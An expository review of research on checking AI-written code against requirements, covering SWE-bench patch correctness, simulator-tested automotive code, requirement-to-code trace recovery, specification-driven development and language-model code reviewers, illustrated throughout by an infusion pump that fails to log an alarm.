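Several groups have checked how many AI patches that passed SWE-bench Verified were correct. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines that the original tests missed, then write plausible but wrong versions of the human fix and further tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of 100 rejected patches that the team classified by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, typically because they handled the main case but missed an edge case.

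Their analysis of which lines were relevant covered only the function or class that the patch changed. They acknowledge that this can miss dependencies between modules, so the stronger tests were probably least effective at checking requirements that span components.

Some of the stronger tests could also reject correct code, because they required incidental details of the human fix. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before publishing their results. The original tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

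Overly strict tests may still be inflating the one-in-five figure substantially. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 90 of the patches, all for the Django web framework. They reclassified eight of the 60 "wrong" patches as correct, mostly because the failing test checked something like a helper function's name. They also reclassified three of the 30 "correct" patches as wrong, after finding untested inputs that the human fix handles and the patch doesn't. A Claude model judged that 32 of the 55 patches they finally counted as wrong had failed a test for behaviour that the task description may not have required. If the whole benchmark is like this sample, the share of patches that break a stated requirement is well below one in five.

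It is unfair for a benchmark to mark down an agent for missing a requirement it never received. In a safety-regulated project, however, missing such a requirement is a real fault if it exists in another document. The 25 patches with the missing text conversion resemble the pump's missing log entry more than a dispute about a helper function's name.

Comparing patches with the human fix raises the oracle problem again. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three tools that had passed the benchmark. It found that 7.8% failed the project developers' own full test suite, and that 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix on some input. According to Wu and colleagues, the researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not determine the right behaviour for the other 51, even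 with the code, the task and a working human fix available.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three benchmark projects to judge 296 AI patches as they would any contribution, without telling them who or what had written each one. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and these four accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others solved it but didn't follow the project's standards, which are also requirements that apply throughout the code and rarely appear in a task description.

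The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no feedback. Current agents would probably do better. METR says better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

### Driving code in a simulator

Car makers can test generated code in a simulated vehicle, where physical outcomes help determine whether the code is correct. A collision is a failure regardless of the written requirements. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, describes a loop that tests code this way. A model receives a description of a driving function and writes a controller in Python. A simulator runs the controller through traffic scenarios, and a script turns the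 logs into a short report with details such as the time and speed of a collision. The model then gets one chance to correct its code before the loop restarts.

The loop ran 20 times with GPT-4 for each of two functions. For adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a safe distance, 11 versions passed every test. For an emergency lane change, only two did, and the first was the 26th version. Five smaller open models produced no passing version of the lane change. All 20 runs took less than an hour, so a low success rate wastes little time if the tests reliably identify the good versions.

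Passing the seven scenarios is limited evidence that the code is correct, because the same scenarios guided the corrections and selected the winning version, and with enough attempts some version may pass by luck. The scenarios also held the car's speed constant during the manoeuvre. Nouri and colleagues intend the code to expose gaps in a function's description during the concept phase, and the experts they interviewed insisted on human review before anything like it reached production. One expert said that the model lacks the wider context in which the function will operate.

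In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a rule that the generated code may control only the signal specified for its function. One function had to brake when the car exceeded a certain speed. Three of the models sometimes wrote code that changed the car's speed directly without using the brake, which the researchers counted as a failure because it broke the rule. A test that checked only whether the car slowed down could have passed this code, just as a test that checks only for the pump's alarm passes a function that bypasses the alarm manager.

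Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, put more checks before the simulator. A small open model wrote cruise control in C++, and each version had to compile, pass a static analyser with MISRA rules, and pass unit tests. This took an average of 16.3 attempts over three runs, and the unit tests accounted for about half of them. To guard against code that merely fits the tests, Kirchner and Knoll sensibly withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model and randomly varied the behaviour of the car ahead.

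All three programs kept about 10 metres behind the car ahead and stayed within the limit on acceleration. But Kirchner and Knoll also required the minimum gap to grow with speed, which they derived from the ISO standard for cruise control. They plotted distance and acceleration over time, but not speed. If the required gap is one second of travel, 10 metres is enough only up to 36 km/h. The programs may well have met this requirement, but a steady 10-metre gap isn't evidence that they did.

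### Making tests better at finding omissions

Some developers already rely on tests instead of reading the code. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the programmer Robert C. Martin, who wrote in July 2026 that he had stopped reading his agents' code and instead constrained the agents with tests, coverage targets and other measures. Martin has since retreated somewhat from this position. Seemann is fairly open to the idea, but observes that the most common mistake in test-driven development is failing to write a needed test. Any remedy for cross-cutting requirements has to address these missing tests.

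One remedy is to have a separate party write tests from the requirements, and the safety standards already call for independent checks at their higher levels. Hiding the tests from the coding agent until it has finished also preserves their value as evidence. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that separation isn't enough, because two readers may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Having the tester start from a different document should help more. A tester who begins with the pump's hazard analysis will ask how quickly air reaches the patient, and is then more likely to notice that the clock should start at the first sensor reading.

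Mutation testing checks how well tests detect faults. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the code, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a call, and runs the tests on each altered version. If they all pass, they can't detect that fault. In Yu and colleagues' study, the first set of generated tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to cover unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong versions of the code raised it to 251.

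A mutation tool can't delete a line that was never there, so it would not reveal the missing log entry in `on_air_detected`. It can still give a useful hint. Suppose the battery monitor does log its alarms, and every test still passes after the tool deletes that log call. The team then knows that no test checks the logging rule in the battery monitor, and has good reason to check the other alarm sources. Yu and colleagues could make their wrong versions from a fix already known to work, but new code has no such fix to start from.

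Property-based testing suits cross-cutting requirements better. The tester writes a property that must hold in every run, and a tool generates many random inputs to try to find a run that breaks it. For the pump, the tool could send random sequences of events to the whole program and record what happens.

```
battery low
log: battery
sounder on
sounder off
air detected
motor stop
sounder on        (no log entry for air)
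```

One property, that each alarm must be logged before it sounds, covers every alarm source in the recording, so nobody has to remember to write a logging test for the air detector. If the recording also includes which component switched on the sounder, a second property can check the alarm manager rule.

Metamorphic testing helps when nobody knows the exact correct output but people know how two outputs should relate. If a nurse enters a drug at double the concentration, the pump should deliver half the volume for the same dose. Relations can also be cross-cutting. For example, replaying a sequence of events with the display switched off should produce the same alarm log. A different log would show that the display component contains logging code.

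These methods reduce the number of expected results that people must supply, but someone still has to state the property correctly, and a model that misinterpreted the requirement may get the property wrong. The tool also has to trigger each alarm. If its list of events omits the door switch, even a thousand random runs won't trigger the door alarm, so the program can pass them all even if that alarm breaks the logging rule.

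## How do you find all the code a requirement affects?

The pump's random tests can't trigger the door alarm if the door switch is missing from their list of events. Similarly, checks that read the code can't find a violation in a function that is never compared with the requirement. Suppose a checker detects 95% of the violations in the files it is given, but the search for relevant code finds only 70% of the affected files. The checker then catches about two thirds of all the violations, and even a perfect checker would miss 30%.

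Trace links are meant to show which files a requirement affects, and the standards require projects to keep them. But people often record them late or not at all, and generated code typically has none, as Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues note in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026). Trace link recovery means finding the missing links after the code is written. The search is large even in a small program. iTrust, a healthcare program that researchers use as a test case, has 131 use cases (descriptions of how someone uses the system) and 226 code files. That makes 29,606 possible pairs of use case and file, of which 286 are real links.

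### Retrieving likely files first

Most recent tools narrow the search before a language model checks any code. An embedding model converts each requirement and each file into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The tool keeps the files whose numbers are closest to the requirement's, perhaps 20 of them, and a language model then checks each one separately. This takes less computation than running the language model on every file, but the model never checks the files that the tool leaves out.

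Existing tools can miss most of the files a requirement affects. In UC53, a use case from the tourism program eTour, a tourist submits feedback on a site. The program checks that the tourist hasn't already done so, validates the form, stores the feedback and adds the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. The benchmark links six Java files to this use case, but the tools find only two, both of which use much the same words as the use case. One of the missed files, `SiteTableModel`, contains no mention of feedback, visits, ratings or comments. In another, `ControlData`, only 30 of the 281 lines deal with checking visits.

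The missed files are connected to the two that the tools found. A model that judges each file separately can't follow those connections.

### Reading the whole repository

Language models can now read much more text at once, so Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 one requirement together with every code file in the program. They tested this on eTour, iTrust and the drone-control system Dronology, three Java programs with 116 to 226 files each. For comparison, they also ran GPT-5 inside LiSSA, an existing retrieval tool.

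They used two prompts. The cautious prompt asked which files were linked to the requirement, and the inclusive prompt also told the model to prefer a false link to a missed one. They also tried two ways of checking the first answer. In self-correction, one agent criticises the links and another revises them. In debate, one agent argues that files are relevant, another argues that they aren't, each responds to the other's list, and a third agent decides.

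The table gives averages over the three programs. Precision is the share of returned links that are correct, and recall is the share of real links that the method returned.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, then GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Retrieval, then GPT-5 | Inclusive | 30.2% | 55.1% |
| Whole repository | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Whole repository | Inclusive | 17.8% | 80.9% |
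| Whole repository with self-correction | Inclusive | 26.9% | 66.5% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% |
| Debate | Inclusive | 24.5% | 71.0% |

Suppose ten files are relevant to a requirement. At these rates, retrieval with the cautious prompt finds about four of them and returns about ten files for a person to inspect. Reading the whole repository with the inclusive prompt finds about eight but returns about 45. Debate with the inclusive prompt finds about seven and returns about 29.

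Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that recall rose from 42.3% to 80.9%, but this exaggerates the benefit of reading everything, because the prompt changed too. When both methods used the cautious prompt, recall rose only to 50.4%, at almost the same precision. When both used the inclusive prompt, recall rose from 55.1% to 80.9%, but precision fell from 30.2% to 17.8%.

Having the model read every file removes the limit imposed by shortlisting. On average, the 20-file shortlists contained only 59.5% of the real links, and a model can't find links to files it never receives. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA lowered recall from 51.0% to 42.3% because GPT-5 accepted fewer links.

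Debate helped most when the evidence was indirect. One iTrust use case shows a doctor the patient's name beside a laboratory procedure, but the procedure's record stores only an identification number. The code that turns such numbers into names is in a login class that mentions neither laboratories nor doctors. A single reading missed that class, but the debating agents found it. With the cautious prompt, debate recovered links that a single reading had missed in 12 of the 55 iTrust use cases examined.

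Someone still has to check the results. With the inclusive prompt, debate returned 1,513 links for iTrust, which would take about 50 hours to check at two minutes each. That is far less work than checking all 29,606 pairs, but it would still miss about a fifth of the real links. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better. But a large industrial codebase may not fit into one prompt, and the project would then need some form of retrieval again.

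Reading the whole repository also makes the results depend more on comments and file names. eTour's developers documented it in Italian, and the English translation contains mistakes, including a comment that reverses the meaning of a returned null value. The name `Tourist.java` suggests that the file holds data about tourists, but it only displays a form. With generated code, one model may write the comments and another may later rely on them to find links, so a fluent but wrong comment could easily lead the search to the wrong file.

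### Rules that affect many files

With the inclusive prompt, the debating agents found 83% of the links in eTour and 79% in iTrust, but only 50% in Dronology. Part of the reason is that four Dronology requirements name no component and apply throughout the program. One of them, RE77, requires each waypoint's coordinates to include longitude, latitude and altitude, and the benchmark links it to 76 of the 184 files. GPT-5 read the whole repository with the cautious prompt and found only two of those files, the classes that define waypoints and coordinates. With the inclusive prompt it found 28. Some of the 76 links look doubtful, such as the one to `DummyLockObject`, so GPT-5 may have done somewhat better than its score suggests.

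The pump's logging rule is harder still to trace. It should link to `on_air_detected`, which breaks the rule because it has no logging code. A search for code about logging will find the functions that log their alarms but miss this one.

The benchmarks don't measure whether a method finds code that should implement a requirement but doesn't. Their links connect requirements with code that implements them, so a method could reach 100% recall and still miss every function where the implementation is absent. The self-correction method would probably do worse at finding these functions, because its critic is prompted to reject a link unless the code shows signs of implementing or mentioning the requirement. A critic that followed this instruction would remove `on_air_detected` from the list.

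*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that comes closer to working for the pump. It splits each requirement into an intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and compares each part with a corresponding summary of the code. In one of the paper's examples, "The system shall log all requests", the condition is "for every received request". For the pump, the condition would be "whenever an alarm sounds", which clearly applies to `on_air_detected`. But R2Code averages the match over all four parts, so a function that matched only the condition would score about a quarter of the maximum.

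R2Code also shortlists code before scoring it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss evidence when an implementation is highly scattered. On five public datasets in Java and C#, it improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by an average of 7.4% over the best existing method. On iTrust, it processed 41.7% less text than a standard retrieval method. Its scores aren't comparable with those of Banerjee and colleagues because it divided iTrust into 1,818 pieces of code instead of 226 files.

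A project could search for the condition alone. For the pump, that means listing every function that can switch on the sounder and then checking whether each one logs the alarm first. A program can build most of this list from the calls in the code, without a language model. Someone still has to think of looking for calls to the sounder, and to know every other way code could switch it on.

### Linking the documents to one another

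To search the code for functions that the logging rule affects, people first have to know that the rule exists, and the pump's four rules are in four documents. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested whether language models can find links between documents, such as from requirements to designs, use cases to test cases, and requirements to regulations. With two well-chosen examples in the prompt, the method found 80% to 93% of the links in four datasets, and 40% to 89% of the links it reported were correct. These results are much better than those for code, perhaps because the linked documents use more similar vocabulary.

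One word in the prompt can change the results. When the researchers added "directly" to the question of whether a design element fulfilled a requirement, precision rose from 38% to 49% and recall stayed the same. But a prompt with this word led a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reject nearly every pair. A project that changes its model should therefore measure its link recovery again, even if it keeps the same prompt.

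### Recording links as the code is written

Recovering links would matter less if programmers and coding agents recorded them as they worked. Schlathölter's ReqToCode makes recording them part of building the program. A tool generates a named code element for each requirement in the database, and programmers refer to these elements in the code and tests, for example by writing `trace(SWR_101)` beside the code that implements requirement SWR-101. When somebody retires a requirement, the compiler first warns about every reference to it. After the tool deletes the element, any code that still refers to it won't compile. The tool can also flag code that nobody has edited since its requirement changed.

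A report counts the references to each requirement. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to log validation failures has no references in the code or the tests, so the gap is easy to see. A gap in a cross-cutting requirement is much harder to see. If seven of the pump's eight alarm sources refer to the logging rule, the report shows seven references, and only someone who knows there should be eight will notice that one is missing.

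Schlathölter acknowledges that ReqToCode can't detect a reference that a programmer forgot to add, and that a reference doesn't show that the code is correct. ReqToCode makes the build fail only when code refers to a requirement that doesn't exist, although he writes that any code without a valid reference fails to build. `on_air_detected` would build with no references at all. He describes using ReqToCode on only one project, Ariadne, which is his own implementation of it, so nobody knows yet how well it would work for a large team.

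A language model can also add references as it writes. Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, compared four ways of specifying 70 small Python tasks, using 840 programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5-turbo. One of the four required the model to cite a requirement number on every significant line, and a script flagged any number that wasn't in the specification. Panda tested the script by planting unrequested code, such as extra functions. The script caught 86% of these additions in Claude's programs and 88% in GLM's, with no false alarms.

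The test was easy because the planted code was supposed to cite invented numbers, which are what the script looks for. The additions it missed in Claude's programs had no citation. Panda didn't test real numbers attached to the wrong code. Neither model invented a number in the 210 cited programs without planted code, so the script never caught a mistake that a model had made on its own.

The pump's function could pass this check too.

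```c
void on_air_detected(void) {
    motor_stop();    /* REQ-001: stop the motor within 200 ms */
    sounder_on();    /* REQ-002: raise an alarm */
}
```

Both numbers are real, and both comments are reasonable. But the call to the logging function is missing, so there is no line on which to put a citation for it.

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses links to look for omissions while agents are still writing the code. A language model links each part of a use case to classes and methods in a design. The system then checks whether the code defines or calls those classes and methods, and reports any gaps to the design and coding agents. This could catch a missing log call, but only if the design includes that call.

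Chen and colleagues tested TraceDev on 125 use cases from eTour and another program, SMOS. Its success rate was 53.6% on eTour and 56.8% on SMOS. The eTour rate was more than twice that of either of two earlier multi-agent systems, one of which had left out a condition that the user must be logged in. TraceDev scored 71.7% on eTour on a separate measure of how much of the requirements' meaning the code covered, so the code evidently addressed more of the requirements than it implemented correctly.

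### Making the specification the source

When a programmer develops code by chatting with an agent, the reasons for the code are lost with the chat. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that colleagues can't review that conversation and later agents can't read it. Specification-driven development records the intended behaviour in a specification, from which people or agents produce the code.

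*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, distinguishes three levels of strictness in using a specification. Teams may write a specification to guide only the first version of the code, or keep it up to date as the code changes. At the strictest level, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it. Car makers already do this with Simulink, which generates C code that nobody edits by hand.

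*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that specification review should then replace code review as the main quality gate. This would save a lot of work, but the comparison with Simulink is weak because a language model can write a different program each time it receives the same specification. When Panda's models wrote programs from the same specification without citations, the text of the programs had an average similarity of 0.75 for Claude and 0.64 for GLM, where 1 means identical. Differently worded programs may behave the same way, but a safety-regulated project would have to show that they do each time it regenerated the code.

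The evidence that better specifications lead to better code is modest. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that repositories with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines. The correlation was weak (−0.18) and may exist only because careful teams write both better specifications and better code. A developer in the same study doubted that anyone would read all the documents agents produce.

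*CodeSpec* (2026) tested an agent that works from specifications it can execute. On 200 tasks of adding features to software, the agent's average pass rate was 49.9%, compared with 37% to 46% for four other agents. It fully solved 28 tasks, and the next best agent solved 26.

Specifications can also become a formality. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which coding agents wrote much of the material. In six projects, agents committed every specification, and one student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec". Fourteen percent of the specifications were committed together with the code they described, so the project history can't show which was written first. The share of code lines the researchers could trace to a specification ranged from none to over 90%.

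Safety-regulated projects already write specifications before code, but a coding agent may receive only one of the documents that apply. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 44 sources, describes cross-cutting properties as "invisible from within a single generation". An agent that writes `on_air_detected` from the software requirements alone doesn't have the rules in the logging standard. Giving it every document might solve this on a small project. On a larger one, somebody has to choose which rules to include. That means finding the rules that apply to a piece of code instead of the code that a rule affects, and it can miss the same links.

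### False links and correct links to faulty code

Language models sometimes wrongly report that code implements a requirement. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model generated requirements from existing programs and stated which ones the code implemented. People checked 114 of these claims using trace links and rejected seven. Six came from student projects and one from Mattermost, a mature messaging program. Seven errors are too few to show why the projects differed, but they do show that a project can't copy such claims into its trace records without checking them.

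Models' explanations of links are less reliable than the links themselves. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found that models' explanations of how documentation related to code were fully correct in 43% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, although over 97% were at least partly correct. A partly correct explanation is good enough for navigating a program, but for a safety requirement, the missing part could be the condition that the code fails to meet.

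A correct link can also point to faulty code. Suppose somebody links the pump's logging rule to `on_air_detected`. The trace record no longer has a gap, so a tool that only looks for missing links will report nothing wrong. The pump will still sound the alarm without logging it until someone reads the rule and the function together.

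## Can a language model check code against requirements written in prose?

Given the pump's logging rule and `on_air_detected`, a current language model would very probably notice that the function writes nothing to the log. It could still do much worse on a car's software, because a real project has hundreds of rules, some of them vague or contradictory, and the code that must follow one rule may be spread over a dozen files.

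### How NIO's two agents work

The Chinese car maker NIO tried using a language model to check the code for its vehicles' WiFi system against security requirements written in prose. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) describe the process in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*. It uses two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. ruleMiner extracts rules from the requirements, and codeAuditor checks the code against those rules.

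ruleMiner goes through the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only obligations that evidence could show to be broken. "The password shall have at least 12 characters" would qualify, because a shorter password breaks it. "The password shall be strong" would not, unless the document said how to measure strength. The agent treats words such as "random" and "instantly" the same way. It leaves explanations, permissions and examples out of the rules, and records contradictory or vague text in a separate list of defects.

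One entry in that list was about the password policy, which required upper-case and lower-case letters, digits and special characters but gave an example pattern that didn't meet those conditions. Nobody had noticed the contradiction for more than a year. ruleMiner would have had to follow either the conditions or the example when it turned this text into a rule, and codeAuditor would then have checked the code against that rule without any person having decided which was right.

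A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words, and at 0 the same input should ideally give the same output. ruleMiner's output still varied at 0, so the team ran it up to three times and merged the results. Merging recovers rules that one run misses by chance, but not rules that the model misses every time. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests there may be many of those. Three models searched the specifications of 5G mobile networks for gaps. Each stopped finding new gaps after three to five passes, yet only 5% to 17% of the gaps appeared in all three models' results.

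codeAuditor breaks each rule down into points it can look for, such as a minimum length, a permitted value or the event that should trigger an action. It then looks for evidence in the source code, the configuration and the calls between files. A reassuring comment or function name isn't enough for a pass. To report that code breaks a prohibition, the agent has to find a path by which the forbidden thing could happen. On the pump, it would see that `on_air_detected` calls `sounder_on()` without logging first. It would still have to open `sounder_on()`, perhaps in another file, to check that the log entry isn't written there.

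Another NIO requirement was that the WiFi hotspot should switch off automatically when the system was "not in use", but it didn't define that state precisely. ruleMiner marked the rule as low-confidence, but codeAuditor still reported a high-confidence mismatch because the code relied on some local signs of inactivity and didn't appear to check the state of the whole system. Zhou and colleagues class this as a defect in the requirement, which seems right, since those local signs may be what the requirement's author meant. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* makes the general point that a check can reveal that a specification and its code disagree without showing which of them should change.

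The NIO team didn't compare its process with a single prompt containing all the requirements and code, but two other experiments support splitting the work. *CornerCase* (2026) describes a method that extracts constraints from internet protocol specifications and then generates tests near their limits. It produced up to 22 times as many anomalies as asking for tests in one step. In *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), Kamba, Murakami and Sannai had models audit blockchain software. When they asked for bugs in early trials, 88% of the reports were false alarms. They switched to asking the model to argue that the code met one stated property at a time, and to report a problem only where the argument failed.

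Extracting rules can also discard context that a later check needs. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in documents that set out how AI models should behave. A model given only the rules reports conflicts that examples or exceptions elsewhere in the document resolve. If an explanatory note in the pump's logging standard exempted test alarms and ruleMiner omitted it, codeAuditor could reject correct code.

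### What NIO found

The analysis covered 222 items of requirement text and reported 75 issues. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the 75 a person confirmed. For the WiFi requirements, people checked the extracted rules and found none wrong. They didn't check for missing rules, because that would have taken too much manual work.

The WiFi code was mature and had already passed its tests. codeAuditor reported eight findings in it, each marked Fail or Unknown. One was a high-priority fault that the tests had missed, and the developers then fixed it. This is a good result for a method that doesn't require compiling the code or running it in a car.

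The study also reports no false positives among the findings that people inspected, but this is weaker evidence. It doesn't give the number inspected, or how many of the eight findings were Unknown, a verdict that doesn't claim the code is wrong. A few findings remained disputable, which the team attributes to missing trace links between departments rather than to the auditor. Even if all eight findings were correct, that result would be statistically compatible with nearly a third of such findings being false.

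Zhou and colleagues' boldest claim is that the process could verify more than half of the requirements that previously only testing could check. They give no count and don't define "verify". They probably mean that codeAuditor returned a verdict on more than half of these requirements, but a verdict doesn't verify a requirement unless it is correct. They report that people inspected some of the problems it found, but they mention no inspection of the passes, where any false acceptances would be.

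A weaker version of the claim, that reading the code is enough to check some requirements, is easy to believe. For example, anyone who can read the code can usually find the minimum password length it enforces without running a test. But whether the pump's motor stops within 200 milliseconds depends partly on hardware that the source code doesn't describe. NIO could support the stronger version by planting faults in code whose requirements already have trustworthy tests, then comparing the auditor's verdicts with the test results.

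### Faults in the requirements

Dang and colleagues looked much more closely at how well models find defects in requirement text. They distinguish a gap, where the document has no rule for a situation that can occur, from a fork, where it allows incompatible readings. The pump's logging standard has a gap because it has no rule for a full log, and the pump's requirements have a fork because "detecting air" could mean the first sensor reading or the confirmed bubble.

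Simply asking a model to list what a document leaves open gives poor results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given whole specifications and free to work as they liked, produced 530 findings, of which 244 were genuine. In more than a third of the 530, the models reported a freedom that the standard grants on purpose as a defect. Dang and colleagues instead ask the model narrower questions about each step of a procedure: what triggers it, what it changes, what must come before it and whether it must eventually happen. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, this method produced 197 findings. Two experts reading the standard, or a comparison of existing implementations, supported 185 of them.

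Some of these defects cause implementations of the same specification to behave differently. For example, a mobile network can send a base station a list of a device's data sessions to close, but the specification doesn't define what the base station should do if one of them is no longer active. One implementation skips the inactive session and closes the others on the list, while another disconnects the device completely. The researchers confirmed 60 such differences by running two implementations side by side.

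Nobody knows whether the share of NIO's 75 issues that would hold up is closer to the 94% seen with narrow questions or the 46% seen without them. At the lower rate, people would be working through a list in which more than half of the issues are wrong.

Each analysis covered a single procedure in one document, so the method can't find a problem that arises only when two documents apply together. Suppose the pump's hazard analysis requires an alarm to sound within one second, and the logging standard requires the log entry to be written before the alarm sounds. Writing to a nearly full log can take two seconds. Each document is clear and complete, but no program can satisfy both whenever the log is slow. Dang and colleagues list this kind of problem as future work. No published test seems to have required a current model to check a large safety-regulated codebase against several documents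 at once.

### Rejecting correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured the errors that the NIO study couldn't. Jin and Chen took over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one, and they asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked the model to explain the problem and fix the code if it answered no.

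The table gives the results for one of the benchmarks, HumanEval.

| Model | False rejection, direct prompt | False rejection, full prompt | False acceptance, direct prompt | False acceptance, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
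| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs, and the full prompt made this worse. For GPT-4o, the full prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 more false rejections. But false acceptance was not always rare. With the direct prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs in QuixBugs, a small benchmark of classic algorithms.

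Jin and Chen conclude that asking for explanations and fixes biases a model towards assuming that the code has a fault. In the full prompt, the yes or no comes before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have influenced a model that answers straight away. The prompt's wording is a likelier cause, because the model has to do more work only if it answers no, which suggests that no is the expected answer. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate to 58.5%, but Gemini's and Mistral's rates fell slightly.

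Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave when they wrongly rejected correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. They suggest making the model cite the exact clause that the code breaks and give an input that shows the failure. This should help with the pump too, where the model would have to quote the logging rule and name an alarm that sounds without a log entry.

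The rates depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), found that GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of HumanEval's correct programs with the direct prompt and 89% with the full one. These rates are far higher than those from 2026 for the same model and benchmark. The earlier study used only correct programs, so a checker that accepted every program would have had a perfect score. One of its prompts had the model list the requirement's obligations and then check each one, much as NIO divides the work. This prompt cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 48% to 28% but raised them on MBPP, the largest benchmark, from 36% to 52%.

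### Using the model's fix as a test

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen propose a filter for cases where a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o generates from the requirement.

| Original program | Model's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Overturns the rejection |
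| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice |

On HumanEval, the average false rejection rate with the full prompt fell from 55% to 16%, and no model's false acceptance rate rose by more than two percentage points. But the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which largely determine whether a program is correct, and a project with tests that good would have little need for the auditor.

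The filter could do harm if used on the pump's code. Suppose a model correctly rejects `on_air_detected` because it doesn't log the alarm, and proposes a version that does. If no test checks the log, both versions pass and appear to behave the same, so the filter overturns the rejection. The filter is therefore least reliable on faults that the tests don't check for, which are the ones that most need an auditor.

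### Accepting faulty code

In a November 2026 experiment, by contrast, newer models were more likely to accept a wrong patch than to reject a correct one. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review the same 90 Django patches. The models had the problem description and the whole repository, and could run code. They accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering. Raising the effort from low to high reduced the share of wrong patches Opus accepted from 67% to 45% and did not change the share of correct ones it rejected.

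This doesn't mean newer models are worse at finding faults. Every wrong patch in the sample had already passed the benchmark's tests, which had filtered out the easy faults. The prompt also allowed the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, which discourages the speculative complaints that Jin and Chen recorded.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback described the behaviour that made the patch wrong. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated this behaviour as outside what the problem description required, which was defensible for many of the patches. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of them, but six is too few to give a reliable rate.

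Similarly, a model that wasn't given the pump's logging standard could note that `on_air_detected` writes no log entry, conclude that none is required, and pass the function. Someone should therefore read the model's observations as well as its verdict, even when a review passes the code.

Code that leaves something out is particularly easy to accept. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in open-source projects. Tests showed that 101 were defective, and in 76 of those something was missing. One task was to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The patch checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1.

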